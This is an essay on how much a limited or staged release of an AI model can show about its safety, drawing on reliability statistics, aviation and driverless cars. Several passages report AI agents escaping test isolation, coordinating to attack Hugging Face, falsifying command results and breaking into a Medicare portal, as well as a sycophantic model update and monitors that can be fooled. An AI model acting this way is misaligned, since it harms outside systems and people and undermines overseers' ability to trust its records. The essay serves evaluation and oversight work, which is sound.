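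A fixed wait has the advantage that it can start and end without anyone having to decide whether the model is safe. The main alternative is to allow deployment only once the company has convinced auditors with a safety case. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody currently knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He expects auditors under commercial pressure to end up approving dangerous models. A fixed period is harder to dispute, but a company that tests badly can wait 90 days and learn very little.

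Dario Amodei has proposed a similar rule for a different purpose, to keep AI from speeding up its own development too fast. He recommends an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model can help improve future frontier models. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic will start with 14 days and may lengthen the wait. An AI Futures Project proposal, which Anna Wang cites, would require models used in AI research to be at least nine months old.

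Critics of the shorter waits say they would gain too little time. Using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is small because researchers carry on with the best model already available, which is only slightly behind. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes the idea but wants longer waits. He projects that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, with high uncertainty.

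For recalibration, it matters more how much a developer could learn during the wait. With 1,000 week-long tasks at a time and no failures, the rule of three gives:

| Wait | Completed tasks | Failure rates ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 1,000 | above 1 in 330 |
| 14 days | 2,000 | above 1 in 670 |
| 60 days | 8,000 | above 1 in 2,700 |
| 90 days | 12,000 | above 1 in 4,000 |
| 9 months | 39,000 | above 1 in 13,000 |

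Under Anna Wang's rule, these would all be test tasks, so the developer would still have to find out how well the system's behaviour on them predicts its behaviour in use. Amodei's rule, as Lifland quotes it, prohibits only work that makes future frontier models more capable. Under that rule, the company could use the model for other things during the wait, or release it to some of the public, and compare the results with its forecasts.

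Both rules also depend on capability. Anna Wang would cover a family of models once one of its versions is substantially more capable than the last model that completed a wait. A new architecture that was cheaper to run but no more capable wouldn't qualify, although its tests might need recalibrating from the beginning. To cover such cases, the rule would also have to apply to major design changes.

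### Beginning with low-stakes work

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes starting internal research use and external use together once a model has passed its checks, with substantial monitoring of both. *AI Futures Notes* would prefer models to work first in settings with lower stakes than AI research, but grants that internal use might help a company assess a model's alignment. For a model close to automating AI research, it favours public release before any use in that research.

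Low-stakes work provides evidence faster, too. The rule of three depends on the number of observations, and a chatbot that helps people with recipes and homework can produce more in a day than a research team does in a year. A mistake in one of those conversations also does less harm than one in the code that trains the next model. A developer could therefore begin with ordinary conversations among a small random sample of users, and allow the system to work on the company's own research only after the early results are in. Employees could still use it in the meantime for tasks that don't involve the company's weights or security.

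This order works only to the extent that the system behaves the same way when more is at stake. It also leaves some abilities untested, because few people who ask for recipes will also assign the system a week of unsupervised programming. When that work begins, the developer has to start a new count, with 1,000 tasks a week instead of a million conversations a day.

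## What does monitoring of a limited release miss?

The rule of three assumes that the developer notices every failure during the count. If a grader misses a known share of failures, the developer can correct for it with the formula from the earlier worked example. Correction is harder when nobody has asked the grader to look for the failure or when the evidence never reaches the grader.

### A failure that users liked

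On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the checks.

The offline tests generally looked good. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small group of users and tracking their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and although staff had discussed that risk for some time, no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the test results and user data, despite the testers' concerns.

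The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because OpenAI judged the results partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had added a training reward based on the same ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks they probably amplified the shift. A larger trial wouldn't have helped, because it would only have measured users' approval more precisely.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Although the withdrawal was fast, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days of a bad update could affect far more people than a small trial.

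OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block launches over qualitative concerns even when the metrics look good, and planned an extra trial stage for some releases, with users who volunteer to give feedback. The new tests may catch sycophancy, but they won't catch a fault that nobody has identified yet. Testers might notice such a fault, but their impressions have no known error rate, so a developer can't tell how reassuring it is when testers report nothing.

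A developer could also have people read randomly chosen conversations without a checklist and write down anything that bothers them. A thousand conversations would almost certainly include a fault that affects 1 in 100, but would have only a 1 percent chance of including one that affects 1 in 100,000. The readers might also fail to report flattery because they enjoy it.

### People and channels outside the sample

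A random sample of users represents everyone else only if the developer can look at all of the sample's conversations. Williams and colleagues couldn't do this. Besides the exclusions already described, their figures leave out OpenAI's own staff and Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT doesn't keep in a user's history. People may choose such settings for reasons related to misbehaviour, since someone asking about a crime or a private crisis has more cause to hide the conversation than someone asking for a recipe. Businesses that use a model through their own software also give it instructions and tools that ordinary chats never contain.

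The developer can at least work out how much worse the hidden conversations would have to be to change its decision. Suppose it can examine 70 percent of conversations and finds 5 cases of some misbehaviour per 100,000, and the limit for a wider release is 10. If *x* is the rate in the other 30 percent, the overall rate is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × *x*, which stays below 10 as long as *x* is below about 22, more than four times the rate in the visible conversations. Assuming that the hidden rate is below 22 may be reasonable for chats that people just prefer to keep private, but much less reasonable for business software that lets the model change files or make payments.

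A developer can narrow the monitoring gap by running its graders automatically in the channels excluded from monitoring and keeping only the totals. But then nobody can read the flagged conversations to check the grader, so the developer must assume that it makes the same errors there as in ordinary chat. Some customers' contracts may prohibit even automated grading. A system that could distinguish monitored channels from unmonitored ones might also behave differently in each.

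Samples also go out of date. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI observed that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much even a year before. Williams and colleagues list other things that change the mix of conversations, including world events, new third-party tools and the time of year. A new privacy policy may also change which conversations the developer can use. A developer can keep monitoring a small random sample while the system is in service and reweight its early results as the mix changes, but reweighting only works for uses that were already present in the early sample.

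### Graders that need written reasoning

Williams and colleagues checked for misaligned behaviour using graders that read the model's written reasoning. Hiding the reasoning from the graders made forecasts based on WildChat conversations only slightly worse. The average error rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that the most advanced current models relied on natural-language reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring their reasoning is likely to work.

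A developer can't apply either result to a system that writes no reasoning. In the WildChat experiment, the models still wrote their reasoning, and the researchers only hid it from the grader. They also judged the forecasts against rates in real use, which they measured with graders that could read everything. If a new architecture leaves no readable reasoning, the developer also loses that reference measurement.

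The reviewers who check the grader have the same difficulty. They can confirm that an agent deleted a file from the record of its actions, but to confirm that a model hid its uncertainty, they would normally read its reasoning. Without that reasoning, they may do no better than the grader. The developer may therefore be able to recalibrate its graders on the new architecture only for behaviours that reviewers can confirm without it.

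Before the change, the developer can check which behaviours the grader can detect from visible output alone by having it grade the old system's conversations twice, once with the reasoning and once without. If a behaviour's rate barely changes and the grader flags mostly the same conversations, the visible output is probably enough. For other behaviours, the developer can plant known cases, for example by instructing copies of the new system to mislead the user in some conversations, and count how many the grader catches. The result may be too optimistic, because a model instructed to mislead may do it more clumsily than one that learned to mislead during training.

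### Records without enough detail

Cautious statistics don't always make up for a record that lacks detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines software that decides when to override a self-driving car's planned move. The software can fail by overriding the car unnecessarily or by missing a danger, but a coarse log records only that it failed.

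A simplified example with a chatbot shows why this matters. Suppose an assessor thinks that a new system is either sound or unsound, with these failure rates:

| | Prior probability | Needless refusals | Dangerous answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound system | 90% | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 billion |
| Unsound system | 10% | almost none | 1 in 10,000 |

The system then completes 100,000 conversations with one failure. A sound system has a 9 percent chance of failing exactly once, while an unsound one would be expected to fail about ten times and has only a 0.05 percent chance of failing exactly once. If the log records only the number of failures, the assessor's confidence that the system is sound rises from 90 to 99.9 percent.

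Suppose the log also shows that the failure was a dangerous answer. A sound system had about a 1 in 110,000 chance of producing that record, and an unsound one had about a 1 in 2,200 chance. Confidence that the system is sound therefore falls to 15 percent. An unsound system would probably have failed more than once, but a single failure from it is still much more likely than a dangerous answer from a sound system.

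Conservative Bayesian inference reports the least favourable conclusion consistent with the assessor's beliefs, but it can still be too optimistic if the assessor doesn't distinguish between types of failure. The worst case is then chosen only from overall failure rates, which leaves out the possibility that the failure is of a kind that good software almost never produces. In one of Salako and Muhammad's scenarios, which has two failure types, the software makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then fails once. An assessor who tracks failure types may need about 10 trillion more correct decisions to return to 95 percent confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as one who ignores them. If the assessor can't rule out that good software never fails in one of the two ways, no number of correct decisions is enough.

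When there were no failures, the missing detail made no difference to the result. A developer can therefore keep a coarse log for months without noticing the problem until the first failure, when it has to decide whether to continue the release.

Salako and Muhammad recommend that an assessor with only a coarse log work out the confidence for every type the failure could have been and report the lowest. In the chatbot example, that is 15 percent. This is safe but can be too pessimistic to be useful, and it requires a complete list of the possible types, which developers are unlikely to have for a new architecture. It is better to store the whole conversation, along with the model version and the tools it had, so that people can classify failures later, although this takes more storage and gives users less privacy.

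Safeguards can also hide what would have happened without them. If the car's software brakes and there is no crash, that doesn't show that braking was necessary. If a monitor stops an agent that seems about to delete a database, nobody sees what the agent would have done next. Engineers can simulate what would have followed without the intervention, but the result depends on how realistic the simulation is.

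### Agents that share what they find

In July 2026, OpenAI put tens of thousands of AI agents through a cybersecurity test, each supposedly isolated from the others. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI didn't know its agents were doing this, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

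This happened in a test, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by mistake, so the numbers don't show how often released agents would do the same. But the incident undermines the assumption behind the rule of three that the outcomes of different runs are independent.

When one agent found a weakness in Hugging Face and another confirmed it on the shared message board, hundreds more began to exploit it. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon joined in. Some agents risked ruining their own task to run experiments whose results would help the others. An agent working alone has no reason to do that, so tests of single agents wouldn't have revealed this behavior.

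This kind of dependence makes a clean record much less informative. If 1,000 independent agents each finish a task without a failure, the developer can rule out failure rates above about 1 in 330. If the same agents work in ten groups whose members succeed or fail together, the developer has only ten independent observations and can rule out only group failure rates above about 1 in 4.

A limited release also gives agents fewer chances to interact. Increasing the number of agents from 1,000 to 100,000 multiplies the number of possible pairs by about 10,000. A behaviour that begins when two agents happen to interact could therefore become common in the large release without ever having appeared in the small one.

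The developer can count groups instead of agents, and run many agents together in a sealed environment before releasing them. Counting groups requires many more agents, because a thousand observations take a thousand groups. Sealing the environment may not work, since OpenAI's agents were in a test environment too. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

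Salako and Muhammad show how an assessor can allow for some doubt about independence. In their example, a cautious assessor's confidence rises at first as the clean record grows but eventually falls, because an unreliable system can also produce a very long clean run if conditions happen to stay easy.

The records of the July incident weren't fully reliable either. In about 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined, agents had falsified the results of some of their own commands. The cases it found were small trials, but it couldn't rule out that it had missed others. A small part of the agents' activity was also missing from the data. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

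The agents' written reasoning helped investigators because it often openly described what the agents were trying to do, and the agents seemed uninterested in disguising it. With an architecture that leaves no such text, investigators would depend much more on the kind of record these agents had learned to falsify. Developers can store logs where agents can't reach them, but this may not be enough. METR's June report found that real monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled.

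### Failures that come to light late

A failure can also enter the record too late to affect the decision. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the timeline, based on documents that the government tabled in parliament:

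| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI has documented the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office has heard of the breach | 92 |

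The OpenAI agent that got into a Medicare portal lacked the usual safeguards of public models. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the incident happened during internal training and evaluation, so it wasn't part of any monitored release. OpenAI found it while reviewing earlier activity after the Hugging Face attack, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). If failures in a limited release took as long to find, a developer that made its decision after three weeks would have counted none of them.

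A developer that knows how long failures usually take to surface can correct for the delay, as epidemiologists do with recent case counts during an outbreak. Suppose that 40 percent of the failures eventually found in earlier releases had surfaced within three weeks. If the developer knows of 4 failures three weeks into the new release, it should expect about 10 in total. If it knows of none after *n* conversations, the upper limit on the failure rate is 7.5/*n* instead of 3/*n*. The correction assumes that the new system's failures surface as quickly as those of the old one, but they will probably take longer if they are harder to recognise.

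Searching old records more thoroughly shortens the delay but is expensive. OpenAI's review covered 50 petabytes of data and cost more than $500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Reviewing Its Agents' Activity Costs Over $500,000 a Day* (2026). On September 29, more than three months after the Medicare breach, OpenAI discovered that its agents had also entered a New South Wales government website in June.

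Earlier notice to the people affected would help too, and OpenAI has acknowledged that it should have shared its preliminary findings with Australia sooner. A deadline for giving notice could have removed most of the 29 days between August 12 and September 10, but it wouldn't have shortened the time OpenAI took to find the breach.

### Harms too slow for a log

Some harms don't appear as a failure in any single conversation. A chatbot that agrees with a lonely user slightly too readily may do no damage in any one reply, but after six months of daily use that person may trust it more than their friends. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's first explanation of the sycophantic update, which was that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A grader that reads one reply at a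 time also misses those changes.

Other harms are spread thinly over many people. Bengio and colleagues include effects on jobs and on human autonomy among the risks of general-purpose AI, and warn that evidence on AI's risks is "slow to emerge and difficult to assess". If a million office workers each become a little worse at writing without help, their conversations will look like ordinary requests for writing help, so a grader will have nothing to flag.

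To detect such effects, a developer has to compare people instead of conversations. It could randomly assign users to the old system or the new one, follow both groups for six months, and ask them about their lives. Suppose 10 percent of users of the old system say they have withdrawn from their friends, and the new system raises this to 11 percent. The study would need about 15,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

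A large company could easily recruit that many people, but if a new model is released every 73 days, two newer models would be out before the study ended. People assigned to the old system might also use a similar chatbot from another company, which would hide part of the effect. The comparison would also miss harm to people who never use the system, such as workers who lose their jobs because their employers adopted it.

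## What can a clean record say about rare catastrophes?

Even if monitoring misses nothing and every report arrives on time, a limited release without a catastrophe is only weak evidence that none will occur later. Aviation engineers faced the same problem, and two papers from 1993 explain why longer testing doesn't solve it.

### A billion hours without a failure

Civil aviation rules require catastrophic failures of an airliner's critical systems to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that this requirement is less extreme than it sounds. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

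By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this requirement takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years for a single system. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli set a stricter limit of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculated that, at that rate, testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

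Fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data on how the failure rates of six programs fell as researchers removed each bug. Even if the trend continued indefinitely, finding the last bug that had to be removed to reach the required reliability would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing. The bugs that remain late in testing rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A single user would probably never encounter such a fault, but it would cause about 200 errors a year across a million copies running continuously.

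A popular chatbot gathers experience much faster than an aircraft does, but its acceptable rate of catastrophic failure also has to be far lower. Suppose people would accept a catastrophe at most once in a century of full use. Showing that the system meets this limit would take three centuries of full use without a catastrophe. Growing the user base doesn't shorten that time, because it also adds chances for a catastrophe to happen. With a release to only 1 percent of users, it would take 30,000 years.

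Computers can now run very long simulated tests cheaply. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) welcome this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and stress that they never proposed a fixed numerical limit on what testers can show. But in such tests, the main doubt becomes whether testers can trust the simulator and the program that judges its results.

A system may be safe even if nobody can show that it is. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, supposes that testing can rule out only failure rates above one in 10,000 hours. If the 100 critical systems on every airliner failed that often, and each failure were catastrophic, there would be about 500,000 fatal accidents a year. The actual number was about 40, from all causes. The systems were much safer than testers could have demonstrated, but people learned this only from flights in service.

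### An even chance of lasting as long again

Littlewood and Strigini also derive a simple rule for how far to trust a clean record. Let *λ* be the system's failure rate per hour, and suppose the assessor starts with a flat prior, which treats every value of *λ* as equally plausible. If failures occur at random at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none in *t* hours is e^(−*λt*). Bayes' rule then makes the assessor's updated belief about *λ* proportional to e^(−*λt*). Scaling it so that the total probability is 1 gives

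*p*(*λ* | no failure in *t* hours) = *t* e^(−*λt*)

For any given *λ*, the chance of surviving another *s* hours is e^(−*λs*). Averaging this over the updated belief gives

∫ e^(−*λs*) × *t* e^(−*λt*) d*λ* = *t* / (*t* + *s*)

where the integral runs over all values of *λ* from zero upwards. When *s* equals *t*, the answer is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. If the assessor wants 95 percent confidence, the record covers only a further nineteenth of its own length.

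The same rule holds almost exactly for conversations. After a million clean conversations in a limited release, the chance that the next million are clean is about one half. A service with 100 million conversations a day handles a million in about 14 minutes.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that the flat prior is unrealistic, since an assessor usually has some reason to trust the design. They therefore also work backwards from a conclusion to the prior belief it requires. In one of their examples, an assessor believes after 1,000 failure-free hours that a system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. To reach that conclusion, the assessor must have put the chance at 45.8 percent before the test, which raised it by only about 4 percentage points.

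A developer might base its prior confidence on its earlier products. If all *n* of them met the standard, and the assessor began with no opinion about the developer's methods, the chance that the next product will meet it is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes give 11/12, or about 92 percent. This assumes that the new product belongs to the same population as the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini warn that it may differ in some important way, and that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. An AI system with a new architecture may well differ importantly from its predecessors. The developer also has to know that its earlier models met the standard, which their clean records don't establish.

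### Why rarer failures leave less evidence

An observation is strong evidence when it is much more likely under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose a dangerous system would cause a catastrophe once in 10 million conversations, and a safe one never would. The safe system is certain to complete a million conversations without a catastrophe, but the dangerous one has a 90 percent chance of doing the same. An assessor who initially thought the system was 50 percent likely to be dangerous should lower that estimate only to 47.5 percent. If the dangerous system would cause a catastrophe only once in a billion conversations, the same record would hardly change the estimate.

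Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that a single result can shift belief on a given testing budget. In her main example, a model gives no harmful output on 520 prompts, and the assessor compares two hypotheses, one of which puts the rate of harmful outputs at half the other. The table shows how far the clean result lowers an initial belief of 50 percent in the higher rate:

| Higher rate | Odds of the higher rate multiplied by | Belief in the higher rate afterwards |
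|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 44% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.997 | 49.9% |

In the last row, a single harmful output would have doubled the odds, making it far stronger evidence than the clean result. A larger test helps, but even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result can halve the odds only if the higher rate is above about 1 in 72,000. For rarer harms, Kaur recommends looking for another kind of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks. Her calculation also applies to a limited release, with monitored conversations in place of prompts.

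### When success lowers confidence

All of these results assume that one conversation's outcome doesn't affect the next. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) examine what happens when an assessor isn't sure of this. In their model, a system may be more likely to fail if it has just failed, so failures cluster. Like Salako and Muhammad, they find that a long clean record can eventually lower confidence, and they show that this happens when the assessor starts with too little confidence.

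A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose an assessor considers three possibilities for a new chatbot:

- It is reliable, and fails in one of every million conversations at random (90 percent).
- It is unreliable, and fails in one of every 10,000 conversations at random (9 percent).
- It is unreliable, but fails only under certain conditions, when it fails every time. These conditions hold 1 percent of the time, in spells that last for years (1 percent).

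The assessor's confidence that the chatbot is reliable then changes as follows:

| Clean conversations so far | Confidence that the chatbot is reliable |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 98.8% |
| 1 million | 97.1% |
| 5 million | 38% |
| 10 million | 0.4% |

The first 100,000 conversations rule out the second possibility, and confidence rises. After that, more conversations without a failure start to lower confidence, because a reliable chatbot should fail about five times in 5 million conversations and has less than a 1 percent chance of not failing at all. The third kind of chatbot has a 99 percent chance of a clean record of any length, as long as the good conditions last. Five isolated failures in the 5 million conversations would have left the assessor almost certain that the chatbot was reliable. Salako and Zhao likewise find cases in which a few failures give more confidence than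 none.

The fall in confidence depends on what the assessor can justify beforehand. If 10 of the 90 percentage points were assigned to the possibility that the chatbot never fails, confidence would level off at about 91 percent. But an assessor would struggle to justify even those 10 points for a new architecture.

Salako and Zhao write that failures can cluster when inputs drift into a region the software handles badly and stay there, when a first failure corrupts the software's internal state, or when the surroundings become steadily harsher, as when an aircraft flies into a storm. Several copies of the software can also fail at once. On June 14, 2020, an Airbus A330 touched down in Taipei and its three primary flight control computers failed almost simultaneously, which disabled the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The crew braked by hand and stopped about 30 feet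 before the end of the runway. The software had been used on 8.7 million flights with no other known failure of this type.

Engineers sometimes try to keep programs from failing together by having separate teams write different programs for the same job. Littlewood and Strigini report that these programs still fail together more often than chance would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Copies of one AI model are much more alike, since they share the same weights and therefore the same weak points. If someone discovers a wording that defeats the model's safety training and posts it online, it will probably work on every copy that day. A clean record over millions of earlier conversations is therefore very little evidence that later ones will be safe.

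### Stages sized to the evidence

Defenders of staged deployment can reply that a developer needs confidence only in the next stage, not proof that the system is safe for all time. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) develop this idea into a method in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. The developer makes the next stage small enough that the evidence so far supports confidence that it will pass without a mishap. If it does, the added evidence justifies a larger stage.

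Let *P* be the assessor's prior probability that the system has no fault capable of causing the mishap. If there is such a fault, the assessor makes no claim about how often it strikes, and the method assumes the least favourable rate. Suppose the next stage will be *k* times as long as the whole record so far. If *x* is the chance that a faulty system would have produced that record, the chance of a clean next stage is

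[*P* + (1 − *P*) *x*^(*k*+1)] / [*P* + (1 − *P*) *x*]

The denominator is the probability of the clean record so far, and the numerator is the probability that the next stage is clean as well. The method uses the value of *x* that makes the result smallest. A frequent fault would probably have appeared already, and an extremely rare one probably won't appear in the next stage either, so the worst case is a fault of intermediate frequency.

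With *P* at 92 percent and *k* at 5, the result is never below 95 percent. A developer who can defend that prior could therefore expand as follows:

| Stage | Conversations in this stage | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 500,000 | 600,000 |
| 3 | 3 million | 3.6 million |
| 4 | 18 million | 21.6 million |
| 5 | 108 million | 129.6 million |

The first stage has no earlier record, so the developer can be only 92 percent confident that it will be clean. Each later stage has at least a 95 percent chance of being clean if the earlier ones were. This schedule expands deployment much faster than the flat prior allows, since that prior would limit each new stage to one-nineteenth the length of the existing record.

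This confidence runs out sooner in a larger release. The 600,000 conversations after stage two support confidence about the next 3 million, which take 300 days to reach at 10,000 a day but only three days at a million a day. Bishop and colleagues give a similar warning about a fleet that grows by the same number of vehicles every month. After one clean year, its record supports confidence for about 17 more months, compared with five years if the fleet had stayed the same size.

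Bishop and colleagues grant that their method "does not create evidence out of thin air". The pace depends heavily on *P*, as their published values for 95 percent confidence show. The last two columns below follow from those values:

| Prior confidence that there is no such fault | Largest next stage | Further stages to get from 100,000 conversations to 100 million | Chance of a mishap at some point, at worst |
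|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 5 times the record | 4 | 8% |
| 82% | the same as the record | 10 | 18% |
| 50% | a fifth of the record | 38 | 50% |
| 7% | a twenty-fifth of the record | 177 | 93% |

The 95 percent applies to each stage separately, so the risk accumulates over the rollout, and only the prior confidence limits the total. If a system has a fault, smaller stages delay the first mishap but don't prevent it.

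Bishop and colleagues think high prior confidence is plausible for something like a self-moving factory crane with a simple safety system that engineers can check thoroughly. They don't expect it for cars on public roads, where they propose the method only for the early period. The developer of a new AI architecture would again have to rely largely on safety tests, which the release is supposed to check.

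Even a modest doubt about the prior safety argument can greatly increase the estimated risk. In slides for a June 2025 workshop, Strigini (2025) considers an argument that puts the probability of a mishap at 1 in 10 million per mission. If there is a 10 percent chance that the argument is wrong and the true figure is 1 in 100, the overall probability is about 1 in 1,000, or 10,000 times the original claim. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly wrong a thorough assessment can be. Strigini (2025) adds that safe operation without surprises, under strict monitoring, will gradually reduce this doubt.

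### When the first failure is the catastrophe

Suppose a developer follows the five-stage schedule with a system that, unknown to anyone, fails once in a million conversations. The system has a 45 percent chance of failing during the first two stages and a 97 percent chance by the end of the third. If each failure injures one person and the developer withdraws the system after the first, staging has worked very well, because one person is injured instead of the roughly 130 who would have been over all five stages. If a single failure is an irreversible catastrophe, the same schedule has probably prevented nothing, because the developer withdraws the system only after the catastrophe has happened.

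Small stages limit harm only when the harm grows with the size of the stage. A car crash injures the people nearby, and a company with ten cars on the road will have far fewer crashes than one with ten million. But an AI system that copied itself beyond its developer's control, or gave one user decisive help with a biological weapon, might do as much damage after a release to 1,000 people as after a release to everyone. A small stage still makes such an event less likely while the stage lasts, because fewer people are using the system.

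Bishop's 2013 paper offers another defence, which is that engineers learn from failures and remove their causes. If engineers have a probability *f* of successfully fixing a fault each time it causes a failure, the fault will cause 1/*f* failures on average before it is gone. If a fraction *a* of failures lead to accidents, then *N* faults will cause at most

*N* × *a* / *f*

accidents on average, however long the fleet operates. Bishop's aviation example has one fault, a 10 percent chance of fixing it after each failure, and one accident per 1,000 failures. That gives 10 failures but only 0.01 accidents over the life of the fleet, if the operator grounds it during each repair. If the fleet keeps flying for the three months that each repair takes, the figure rises to 0.021.

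This bound is low because 999 of every 1,000 failures are near misses, in which a pilot or a backup system prevents an accident. When every failure is an accident, *a* is 1 and the same formula gives 10 accidents. The argument also assumes that engineers don't introduce new faults, and Bishop acknowledges that relying on it may expose early users to more risk than later ones. Some failures of AI agents, such as a sandbox escape that harms nobody, are near misses. The argument is convincing for catastrophes that usually happen only after several such near misses.

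Bootstrapping has no comparable way to recover from a mishap. After one, the assessor knows the system has a fault, so *P* drops to zero and the method gives no further guarantee. Bootstrapping also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes between stages.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best practical test of both arguments so far, because companies have expanded their use in stages and counted the results. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, estimated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. In the United States, there is roughly one death per 100 million miles of human driving. Showing with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars are at least as safe would take 275 million miles without a death. According to Strigini (2021), that is 12.5 years of continuous driving for 100 cars at 25 miles an hour.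 Kalra and Paddock found that some other comparisons would take hundreds of billions of miles. They concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) used conservative Bayesian inference in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* and found that prior confidence reduces the test distance required. An assessor who is already 90 percent confident that the cars are 100 times as safe as required needs only 69 million miles. But someone has to justify that prior confidence, and 69 million miles was more than three times as far as Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven by then.

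Waymo has since reached that distance by putting its cars into service. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) had described this advantage of early release, saying that widespread use would bring more miles, faster learning and quicker gains in safety. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports that, by the company's figures, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had. These figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes, more than enough to measure a rate, where human drivers would have had just over 1,000.

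An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. They had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. The advantage varied by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports a crash rate 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. Staged deployment has therefore provided the evidence about ordinary crashes that testing before release could not.

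There is much less evidence on deaths. Waymo's 271 million miles are almost exactly the distance in RAND's example, but that calculation assumes no deaths and no changes to the cars over the whole distance. Developers usually update their software as the miles accumulate.

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101, and that there had been a separate incident with highway patrol vehicles. The DMV called the repeated incursions an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered these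 rides in only five of its operating areas.

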